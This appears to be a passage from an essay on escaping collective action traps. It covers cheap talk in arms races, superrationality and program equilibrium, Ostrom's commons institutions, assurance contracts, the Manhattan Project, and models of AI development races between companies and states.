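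The objection depends on whether a hunter who goes after hare gains when the other hunter goes after stag. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, he gets 3 whatever she does. He therefore has no reason to lure her into hunting stag, and she has less reason to doubt him if he says he will hunt stag. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) report laboratory experiments in which talk helped in both kinds of game, but much less in Aumann's.

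They also report a reply by the economist Joseph Farrell, who found the objection compelling if people choose their move before their message, but was less sure if they talk before deciding. Two people who have just agreed on restraint may each see keeping the agreement as the obvious choice. But that is a psychological tendency, and it doesn't show that a promise carries information.

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows that cheap talk can convey information even when each side wants the other to disarm. In its model, two states decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building but not the other's.

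To see how their model works, suppose that each state gets 0 if neither builds weapons, and that an unarmed state loses 10 if its rival is armed. Being the only one armed is worth 0.08, and weapons cost each state somewhere between 0 and 8, with every cost equally likely. The 1 per cent of states whose cost is below 0.08 will build whether or not their rival does. The other 99 per cent would prefer that neither side build, but would build if they were sure that their rival was going to.

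A state whose cost of building is 0.15 would hold back against a peaceful rival. But it builds because it faces a 1 per cent chance of meeting a committed builder and losing 10. The same is true of states with slightly higher costs, up to about 0.18. The share of states that build is now 2.2 per cent, and this higher risk leads states with somewhat higher costs to build too. The share rises to 3.8 per cent, then 5.7, then 8, and reaches 100 per cent after 14 steps of this reasoning. Everyone building is the only equilibrium, even though each state is 99 per cent sure that its rival would rather not build.

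Baliga and Sjöström show that this result depends on how the costs are spread. If the other 99 per cent of states all had costs above 4, the chain would stop at once, because none of them would build in response to the first small fear. The result also requires both sides to be unsure of each other's costs. If everybody knew that one state's cost was high, that state could hold back, and so could almost every rival it might face. One state can therefore stop the spiral by credibly revealing that its cost is high.

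When the two states each announce "dove" or "hawk" before they decide, Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which states fall into three groups according to their costs.

| State | Announces | After two doves | After two hawks | After one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | Dove | Builds | – | Builds |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | – | Holds back | Builds |
| Normal (highest costs) | Dove | Holds back | – | Builds |

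A very tough state poses as a dove because it wants to be the only one armed. A normal state calls itself a dove because that gives it the best chance of peace, and it accepts a small risk of being cheated. A fairly tough state cares most about matching what its rival does, so it announces "hawk" to know what will follow. If the rival also announces "hawk", neither builds, and otherwise both do. Aumann's objection fails here because the states all want the same thing from their rival, but to different degrees.

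The talk works by creating a gap in the range of possible rivals. Once the fairly tough states have identified themselves, a normal state that hears "dove" knows its rival is either another normal state or one of the few very tough ones. With no states in between for fear to spread through, the cascade stops for much the same reason as Granovetter's riot did when the person with threshold 1 was missing.

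With the numbers above, both states hold back about 65 per cent of the time when they can talk, and never when they cannot. One state builds against an unarmed rival in 22 per cent of cases, and both build in the remaining 13 per cent. If only one state in 10,000 were a committed builder, both would hold back about 95 per cent of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this figure approaches 100 per cent as committed builders become rarer.

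Talk can therefore achieve a lot in their model, but only under demanding conditions. Nearly every state must prefer joint restraint to arming alone. Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. The states must also settle on this equilibrium rather than one in which they ignore each other's announcements, or another in which both hold back only about half the time. And the normal states must accept occasional betrayal, because cheap talk cannot make the very tough ones reveal themselves. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, a false dove who signed an accord in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's and did not intend to respect it.

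Enemies can learn from talk too. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crises in which a threatened state can back down, stand firm, find allies, arm or strike first. He concludes that adversaries' statements can change what each believes about the other's intentions, even when the statements carry no penalty in themselves. One side may learn that the other is hostile, so better information doesn't always encourage restraint.

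### Reasoning out of a prisoner's dilemma

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that sufficiently thoughtful players would cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the problem has a rational answer, he reasoned, all rational players will find it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Since everyone does better if all cooperate, cooperating must be the rational choice. He called this "superrationality".

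Hofstadter tested the idea by writing to 20 friends and acquaintances, many of them scientists or philosophers. Each had to choose once, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a pairing with each of the other 19. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. But 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

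The result disappointed Hofstadter. Even some of those who cooperated did so for reasons other than his. The philosopher Daniel Dennett appealed to conscience, saying that he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Hofstadter's argument assumed that intelligent people who think hard about the same problem would reach the same answer, and the trial shows that they need not. A single trial with 20 acquaintances is too little evidence to establish how people in general behave.

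The assumption matters because the argument works only if the players are likely enough to make the same choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint gives each rival 4, joint racing gives each 2, racing alone gives 5 and restraint alone gives 0. If A thinks B will match its choice with probability *q*, whichever option A picks, then A expects 4*q* from restraint and 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*, from racing. Restraint is better if *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This probability would be close to 1 for two copies of the same computer program facing the same problem, but it could easily be near one-half for two companies with different managers and investors.

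Many philosophers reject this calculation even when *q* is high. They say that A's choice may be evidence about what B will do but doesn't affect it, and that A gets more by racing whatever B does. Others reply that A should consider this evidence, because people who reason their way to restraint tend to face others who have done the same, and so tend to do better. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same as the dispute over Newcomb's problem, which is still unsettled. In that puzzle, someone has already predicted your choice and filled a box with money accordingly.

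If A becomes convinced that B is superrational and will hold back, A may be tempted to race and get 5. Hofstadter would answer that B will have the same thought, so both would end up with 2. That answer works only if A and B reason alike through this last step. If B stops one step earlier than A, A can exploit B.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to cooperate without relying on similarity. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that will make its choice, and each program can read the other's text before deciding. Suppose A and B both submit a program that holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own and races otherwise. The programs match, so both hold back and both players get 4. If A submits anything else, B's program races, and A gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so cooperation is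 an equilibrium even though the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

Matching the text exactly makes the method fragile, because a different variable name or an extra space would make two programs written to cooperate race instead. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues designed more tolerant programs, which cooperate if they can prove mathematically that the other will cooperate with them. But two programs that always race are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to expect each other to submit cooperative programs.

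Tennenholtz's players also have two advantages that rivals usually lack. Each can read the program that will make the other's decision, and neither can change its program after the other has read it. A company can publish a policy of holding back as long as its rivals do, but the rivals can't be sure the company will follow it, and the board can rewrite it the following week.

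## The case that awareness must first build institutions

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick gave Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins a serious brain injury. His teammate Don Awrey vowed to wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said. But in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew Awrey didn't wear one. Another player had told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without one "because the other guys don't". If the league forced everyone to wear one, he said, "nobody would mind". According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players almost always favour such a rule when they vote in secret.

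The players had different reasons for not wearing helmets. Some believed that a helmet would make them play worse. If that mattered enough to them, they were in a prisoner's dilemma and would have gone without a helmet no matter what the others did. Others feared ridicule, which would disappear if everyone wore a helmet, so they were in an assurance game. A compulsory rule works in both cases, and it also removes the stigma. Schelling observed that a hockey player who chooses a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the one his league requires.

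The National Hockey League required helmets in 1979, though only for new players. Most players already wore them, so a rule was not the only way out. Still, the story illustrates the third position on awareness, that knowing about a trap helps mainly when it leads people to change the rules. The hockey players already had a league that could do this, but many people in traps must first create an institution that can.

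### Stealing water in Spain

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied farmers, herders and fishers who had tried to escape collective traps. Among the successes she describes are the irrigated lands around Valencia, where farmers have managed their canals under their own rules for at least 550 years. Rain is scarce there, and a farmer who takes water out of turn during a drought may save a whole crop but leave his neighbours with less water.

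The farmers on each main canal elect an official called a syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. When water is low, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer takes what he needs without wasting any. A farmer who isn't ready to open his gate when the water arrives misses his turn, so the next farmer in line waits nearby and watches. Guards hired by the syndic patrol the canals, the farmers watch the guards, and a syndic who shares out the water unfairly can lose his job. Disputes go to a court of syndics that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The court uses no lawyers and decides at once, and the syndic of the canal in question takes no part.

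Records of fines survive from Castellón, which had a very similar system. Guards and farmers there brought 441 successful cases in 1443 and 499 in 1486, and the accuser kept a third of the fine. About 200 cases a year involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that the 1,000 or so irrigators had 25,000 opportunities a year between them to steal, which puts the recorded rate of theft below 1 per cent. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would have been only about 3 per cent.

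The fines were usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Ostrom thinks this was sensible, because a heavy fine would make a normally honest farmer resentful in a desperate year, while a small one reminds him of the rules and shows everyone else that thieves get caught. Persistent offenders face harsher penalties. In Japanese villages that shared mountain forests and meadows, a guard might settle for some cash and sake from an occasional offender, but the village could ostracise or even banish a serious one.

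A fine of a few pennies would not by itself stop a farmer from breaking the rules to save his crop. Ostrom's explanation is that most people will keep to a rule if they are confident that most others are keeping to it, and that monitoring gives them this confidence. In the assurance game, this means the guards kept each farmer's estimate of his neighbours' honesty above the threshold for cooperating.

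Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the systems that lasted. Under these principles, it is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie. The rules suit local conditions, and most users can take part in changing them. Monitors are users or answer to them. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Governments do not challenge users' right to organise. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations operate within bigger ones.

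The six cases she judged robust had all the principles that applied to them, and none of the five failures had more than three. She had derived most of the list from the successes, so the fact that they fit it proves little. The contrast with the failures is better evidence, though it comes from a small number of cases that she chose herself. She called the list "quite speculative".

### Too many nets

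The fishers of Mawelle, in southern Sri Lanka, also had ingenious rules. They caught anchovies in half-mile-long nets that they hauled in from the beach, which had room for two nets at a time. They took turns in an order that gave each net a fair chance at the best places and times of day. An anthropologist who spent two years in this often violent village never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

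The trouble came from the number of nets. Each net had eight owners, so with 20 nets, one share brought in 1/160 of the year's catch. If a man left his share to two sons, each would get 1/320. But a son who helped pay for a twenty-first net would own a full share, which brought in 1/168. It therefore made sense for him to help build one, although each additional net eventually brought in less than it took from the others.

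A 1933 law limited the village to the 32 nets it already had, but officials did not enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. The fishers petitioned the government four times before an official agreed to a new limit of 77. In the 1960s a local entrepreneur persuaded his member of parliament to have more nets registered, and a rival did the same. The other fishers twice kept the new nets out by restarting the rotation just before those nets were due. Their third attempt to do this ended in a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the newcomers got their turns. The village ended up with 108 registered nets when 20 to 30 would have been enough.

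The fishers knew what more nets would do, and many had campaigned for a limit. Ostrom wrote, "This was not a problem of ignorance." The fishers lacked the power to keep newcomers out, and the officials who had that power used it for their political friends.

### Making cheating costly later

One obstacle to escaping a prisoner's dilemma is that cheating brings an immediate gain. When the game is repeated, cheating can also bring later losses, as it did for the ten developers when each would race for ever once any of them had raced. If A and B make the same threat in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, A gains 1 by racing first (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4).

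Let *w* be the weight A gives to the next round compared with this one. It depends on how patient A is and how likely a next round is. The later losses add up to 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ and so on, or 2*w*/(1 − *w*). That total is at least as large as the gain of 1 when *w* is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3. A rival that cares half as much about the next round as about this one would therefore hold back.

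Permanent retaliation needs no contract or court, but it does need information. Ostrom objected that models of this kind assume everyone knows what everyone else did in the last round, when people in real commons spend a lot of time and money finding out. Permanent retaliation also lets one mistake end cooperation for good. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each round that one side wrongly thinks the other has cheated, cooperation will last only 20 rounds on average. None of the lasting systems Ostrom studied worked like this. They used small penalties, which let people punish an offence without ending the whole arrangement.

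### Signing only if others sign

Another obstacle is the fear of acting alone. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok imagines a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps build a successful dike gets 900, and one who lets the others build it gets 950. If too few people help, the dike fails and those who helped lose 100.

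The mayor can remove the risk of losing 100 by announcing that work will start only if enough people sign up. This is an assurance contract, a commitment that binds nobody until enough others have joined. A company's offer to pause if its rivals do is a looser version of this. If the mayor requires everybody to sign, he also removes the temptation of the 950, because nobody can have a dike without helping.

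Even then, everyone may stay at home. If walking to the town hall takes a little effort, a resident who expects somebody else not to go has no reason to go either. Tabarrok's solution is to pay those who signed if the contract fails. He calls this a dominant assurance contract, because signing becomes the better choice whatever the others do.

It can be applied to the ten developers, each of whom gets 7 if all restrain themselves and nothing if all race. Suppose a pledge of restraint takes effect only if all ten sign, and signing costs 0.1 in legal fees. A developer that expects another to refuse won't sign, to save the 0.1. But suppose an outside sponsor promises to pay each signer 0.5 if the pledge fails. A developer that signs then gets 6.9 if the others all sign and 0.4 if any of them refuse, compared with nothing if it refuses itself. All ten should therefore sign, in which case the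 sponsor pays nothing.

The bonus does not remove Olson's objections to such pledges. Each developer will hope the others sign without it if nine signatures are enough, and can hold out for more than the bonus if all ten are needed. A developer that really prefers to race may refuse, and the sponsor must then pay the others while the race continues.

Laboratory results are encouraging. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Tabarrok co-writes, describes an experiment in which several owners had to agree for a sale to go through, and owners could earn more by holding out. By the second half of the sessions, enough owners agreed nearly twice as often in groups offered a bonus as in groups without one. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* that bonuses reserved for early contributors also worked well.

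Dominant assurance contracts are harder to use when the sponsor doesn't know how much each person wants the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where people's valuations are private and evenly spread and the sponsor sets the terms to maximise profit, the project goes ahead only about half the time. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that this uncertainty prevents such contracts from raising much money under most realistic conditions.

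All these contracts also depend on people doing what they signed up to do. Each of the ten developers would still gain 2 by signing the pledge and racing in secret.

### What rivals must be able to see

Verification deals with secret cheating. Schelling pointed out that some choices are visible to everybody, such as wearing a helmet, while others can be revealed or concealed, such as having a loaded gun. A person who has not fouled a public pond may have no way to prove it. Sometimes others can see only the total, not each person's conduct. If the fish are disappearing but nobody can tell who is overfishing, any retaliation will hit honest fishers too.

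People can choose rules that are easy to check. Ostrom noted that a closed season is easier to enforce than a limit on each fisher's catch, because anyone fishing out of season is plainly breaking the rule. Some arms treaties similarly limit weapons that inspectors can count. But the easiest thing to count may not be what matters, and a rival that keeps to a limit on one thing may race on another.

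Inspectors must also detect cheating soon enough to deter it. In the repeated game above, each side learned about cheating after one round. If A can race undetected for several rounds, it gets 5 instead of 4 in each round until B retaliates. When detection takes *n* rounds, restraint is worthwhile only if *w* raised to the power *n* is at least 1/3.

| Rounds before B finds out | Smallest weight on the next round that keeps A honest |
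|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If each round lasts a month, a year's delay means A must value next month at least 91 per cent as much as this one. Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay, provided they see the right things and can tell the company's rivals what they find.

Verification alone can be enough in an assurance game. But in a prisoner's dilemma, evidence that the others are holding back only shows a rival that it could safely race, unless racing has consequences.

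### Giving someone the power to punish

A law can impose those consequences without another round. If an authority fined A and B more than 1 for racing, their prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, because racing against a restrained rival would pay less than 4. A fine of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice for each player, whatever the other did. If the authority caught only one offence in four, these fines would have to be four times as large.

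Mistakes weaken the deterrent further. Suppose the authority fines 60 per cent of those who race but also, by mistake, 40 per cent of those who hold back. Racing then raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so it adds only a fifth of the fine to the expected penalty.

A central authority can bind participants who would never sign a pledge, and it can work even if the rivals will never meet again. It can also reorganise a contest instead of punishing people, as the central match for American medical residents did. But somebody has to make the authority do its job. Ostrom complained that theorists often bring in an outside enforcer without explaining why it would watch or punish anyone.

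An enforcer strong enough to stop a race is also strong enough to abuse its position. A firm that treats its workers badly may lose them to a competitor, but, as Ostrom noted, a ruler faces no such pressure to design good rules. Even well-meant control can destroy arrangements that were working. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers who had looked after them together felt they had lost control and began to overexploit them. In 1978 the government started handing forests back to the villages, with encouraging results.

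Outsiders may also have good reason to hope a group stays in its trap. Schelling warned that the people trying to organise themselves might be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or "conspirators organizing a monopoly". Companies that agree to slow down and punish those who don't could be protecting the public, shielding themselves from competition, or both.

### Who will build the institution?

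The main objection to this position is that building an institution is itself a collective action problem, as Olson argued about lobbies. Ostrom quotes the political scientist Robert Bates, who made the same point about new rules in general. He added that even in an assurance game, participants may disagree about which rules to adopt, because different rules suit different participants. The social theorist Jon Elster made a similar point about punishment, which benefits the whole group but burdens the punisher.

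Ostrom replied that Elster's problem is often smaller than it looks, because monitoring can benefit the person who does it. A farmer waiting for his turn at the canal watches his neighbour because he wants the water, and in Castellón an accuser kept part of the fine. People who monitor also learn whether others are complying, which they need to know to decide whether to keep complying themselves.

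She answered Bates that people rarely have to build an institution in one step, and supported this with the example of a race to pump water from underground basins near Los Angeles. For decades, cities and companies took out water faster than it was replenished. Sea water was seeping in, and lawyers had advised their clients to pump as much as they profitably could.

The pumpers began by forming voluntary associations with modest fees, which paid for technical studies. Until then, each pumper had known little more than that the water in its own wells was falling. Once they had the same facts, they went to court to agree on limits, and the state helped with the costs. Later they created a public district that could tax pumping. Each step brought some benefit before anyone had to pay for the next, and users of one basin could learn from neighbouring basins. The pumpers could organise before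 they fully understood their trap, because the early associations helped them to understand it.

The same approach failed in the Mojave Desert, in the same state and with the same legal tools. Officials used a lawsuit to try to settle water rights across a vast region at once, before water users had agreed that the whole region was short of water or on whose rights should come first. They suspended the lawsuit in 1974.

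Ostrom listed six conditions that make people more likely to change their rules, and awareness is only one of them. It comes first, and she thought it the most important: most of the people believe they will be harmed if the rules stay the same. The other five are that the change would affect them in similar ways, that they care about the future, that information is easy to get and rules are easy to enforce, that they trust one another, and that the group is small and stable.

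Her reply to the objection is weakest where the other conditions are missing. Farmers who are lifelong neighbors have reputations to protect, but rivals with few shared norms may care little about each other's opinion. In Turkey's Bay of Izmir, 1,800 fishers with different boats and conflicting interests never agreed on rules for sharing the catch.

High stakes also make restraint harder. If the payoff for racing alone in the repeated game were 20 instead of 5, the weight players must give the next round to sustain restraint would rise from 1/3 to 8/9. When actions are hidden, there may be no equivalent of the neighbour waiting at the gate, and somebody has to pay for monitoring separately.

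The California pumpers also relied on courts and a state government that already existed. Each of Ostrom's cases lay within a single country, and the largest involved about 15,000 users. The later *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, counts large resources that depend on international cooperation among the most difficult to manage. Rivals in different countries have no common court that can settle their shares and enforce the result.

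Building an institution step by step also takes time, and people must be able to survive their early mistakes. The groundwater basins near Los Angeles withstood several decades of overpumping while their users worked out what to do. Participants in a race that one of them could win permanently within a few years might not have that long. A rival that expects such a win also has no reason to fear retaliation in the next round.

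## The case that awareness can make a race worse

Awareness of a trap can do harm, because anyone who learns that a technology is dangerous also learns that it is powerful, and may decide to build it before somebody worse does.

### Fear of a German bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could release huge amounts of energy, perhaps in a bomb. After German chemists found in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split, he first asked physicists outside Germany not to publish results that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results in April 1939. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have an unsurpassable advantage.

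Szilard then helped start an American project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, telling President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a small committee. The project became huge only after British scientists, who also feared a German bomb, concluded in 1941 that such a weapon was practical.

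Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. By the end of 1944, the Allies had learned from captured papers how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he learned this, but almost nobody followed him. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Germany surrendered about two months before the first test. By the time of the test, Szilard was petitioning against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms.

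Given what Szilard knew in 1939, he may have been right to want an American bomb, but his case shows that news of a danger can make restraint harder. Suppose restraining alone in the assurance game had a payoff of −10 instead of 0, because the winner could destroy the loser. A rival would then need to be at least 12/13 (about 92 per cent) sure that the other side would hold back before doing so itself, up from two-thirds. A hazard that harms everyone whenever anybody races can have the opposite effect, as it did for the two rivals who both discovered one. The effect of awareness therefore depends in large part on whether people fear the technology itself or fear that an enemy will have it.

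### Founders who feared AI

Several founders of leading AI companies feared AI before or soon after they began to build it. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number one risk for this century". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

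Some OpenAI researchers then grew alarmed at the company's speed and left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

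These people all stood to gain money, influence and scientific credit, so fear was not their only motive. It is also convenient for a founder to say that he is building something dangerous to keep it out of worse hands. Altman's email is better evidence than a public statement because he wrote it privately, though he was writing to a potential backer who shared the fear. At the least, these founders joined the race even though they believed AI was dangerous, and their belief that nobody could stop its development gave them a reason to join.

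### When rivals know how close they are

Information about rivals can also make the existing participants less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

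A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When the maximum capability is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas, when neither team knows either team's capability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows both.

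| Enmity | Maximum capability | Know neither | Know own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, a team that knows neither team's capability expects to win half the time. If it lowers its safety level slightly from 1, its expected benefit from a better chance of winning exactly equals its expected loss from the added risk of disaster, so it gains nothing.

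A team that discovers it is weak has less reason to be cautious. Its precautions matter only if it wins, and it will probably lose, so it gives up some safety for a better chance of winning. If both teams are weak, whichever one wins will have given up some safety.

When the teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from a close race. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.25 higher than its rival's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win with a level just below 0.25, and it would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.25, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader were ahead by 1 or more, it could take full precautions and still win.

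More information can also make a race safer. In the bottom row, where enmity is low and cutting corners matters more, teams that know both teams' capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied the same three conditions in a more general model and found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals compete harder if they learn that they are close, but can be more cautious if they learn that they are far apart.

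Armstrong and colleagues also found that lower enmity always reduces the risk, and that an extra team usually increases it. In the first row, a third team would raise the risk from 0 to 33 per cent even if nobody knew anything about capabilities. This weakens the case for founders joining a race to make it safer, although the model leaves out their main argument, which is that they would be more careful than the others.

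### Talking a race into existence

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) explains that when one state arms or forms alliances to make itself safer, other states tend to feel less safe and do the same, which leaves none of them better off. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy to protect its shipping. A navy strong enough to do that could also threaten any other country's coast, trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

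States can make the dilemma worse by how they describe it. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Jervis also explains how voicing a suspicion can help make it come true. Suppose that in the assurance game A and B are each 70 per cent confident that the other will hold back, so both do. A then says publicly that B may be planning to race. B reasons that a rival with such fears is more likely to race, so its confidence in A falls to 60 per cent, below the threshold of two-thirds, and B races.

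*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) applied this concern to AI. It distinguished the risks of an actual race, such as neglect of safety and a greater chance of conflict, from the risks of describing AI development as a race. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argued that the race between the United States and China for a decisive advantage was a fiction that could become self-fulfilling.

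An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors gives evidence that China has had other priorities. The country's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies have spent far less on it than American ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urge the United States not to provoke it. Published plans are imperfect evidence, because a government can keep a project secret or change its mind.

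The story of a race has been useful to American companies. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

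It is harder to show that such talk has made China race. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that the US government's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. A self-fulfilling prophecy would begin this way, but this is only one person's remark. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may also have mattered more than anything Americans said.

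### Seeing the rival's point of view

In parallel survey experiments published in 2024, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether seeing a security dilemma from the other side helps, given that each side may misread the other. They found thinking typical of a security dilemma among members of the public in both China and the United States, more strongly in China. Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people favoured, but often led them towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary, it could backfire when people saw a threat to their own identity or goals.

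*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) notes that the effect depended on what respondents already believed about the other country. Someone who thinks a rival is hostile may imagine hostile plans when asked to think as the rival does. People may also guess wrong. In Landau-Wells's own experiment, with 839 Americans, some participants explained why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration, and others tried to guess their reasons. Those who agreed that the issue was dangerous guessed better than chance, but those who disagreed did not. Rivals in a security dilemma are often like those who disagreed, because neither thinks of itself as a danger. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) therefore advises American officials to seek out evidence of what a rival thinks instead of relying on imagination.

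Other studies are more encouraging. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, a survey experiment with 6,292 respondents, asking people to consider another country's perspective modestly raised their support for international cooperation, but only among those with weak party loyalties. The experiment covered climate change and nuclear proliferation, issues on which the countries could work together. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which uses data from China and the United States, found that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation.

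A more direct test of awareness is to tell people about the security dilemma itself. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in 2020 and 2023 and prompted some of them to consider that the dilemma works in both directions. The prompt did not readily make the other country seem less threatening. This suggests that awareness didn't help, but not that it did harm.

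All these experiments measured opinions, mostly among people who will never make such decisions. Leaders may not think very differently, however. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between the two groups.

### Knowing the danger without knowing who would stop

People who think shared recognition can help may reply that none of these cases involved the right kind of awareness, which is common knowledge that each side would stop if the other did. Szilard knew about a danger and suspected that he had a rival. The teams in the model learn about capabilities, and the survey respondents tried to imagine a rival's thoughts.

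This answers the experiments and the worry about race rhetoric well. A rival who learns only that the other side is frightened may expect it to race, but credible evidence that the other side will hold back should have the opposite effect. Talk of a race can also hide the possibility of joint restraint, as the railway memorandum did. The remedy would then be to add the missing information rather than keep quiet about the danger.

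The reply works less well against Armstrong and colleagues' model. Its teams already understand the game perfectly, so the model doesn't show that discovering a trap makes it worse. But shared recognition would not always get them out of the trap. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.25, and both teams know it. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it an average payoff of 0.5 and its rival 0.25. Both would prefer full precautions on both sides, which would give them 1 and 0.5. However, if the leader took full precautions, the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.75 and get almost 0.75. The rival would therefore cut corners even if it were certain that the leader would not, so the teams cannot have common knowledge that both would hold back.

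It wasn't true in 1939 either. Nobody had reason to trust a promise from Hitler's government not to build the bomb, and the Americans continued their own program even after they knew that Germany was far behind. The reply is right about what was missing in that case, but nobody could have supplied it.

Even if all the rivals would be willing to stop, they are likely to learn about the danger before they learn that the others are willing. One physicist can discover that a bomb is possible, but establishing that everyone would give it up takes the cooperation of every rival. Meanwhile, the warning may attract new rivals, who will also have to agree.

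## Which game are AI developers playing?

In the first section, lowering the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Most formal models of the AI race published since 2024 differ on this same payoff, which is what a developer gets by racing while its rival holds back. In these models, a developer should generally race if its rival is certain to race. A developer racing alone would probably win, but its AI might cause a disaster, and a large enough risk of disaster would make racing alone worse than joint restraint.

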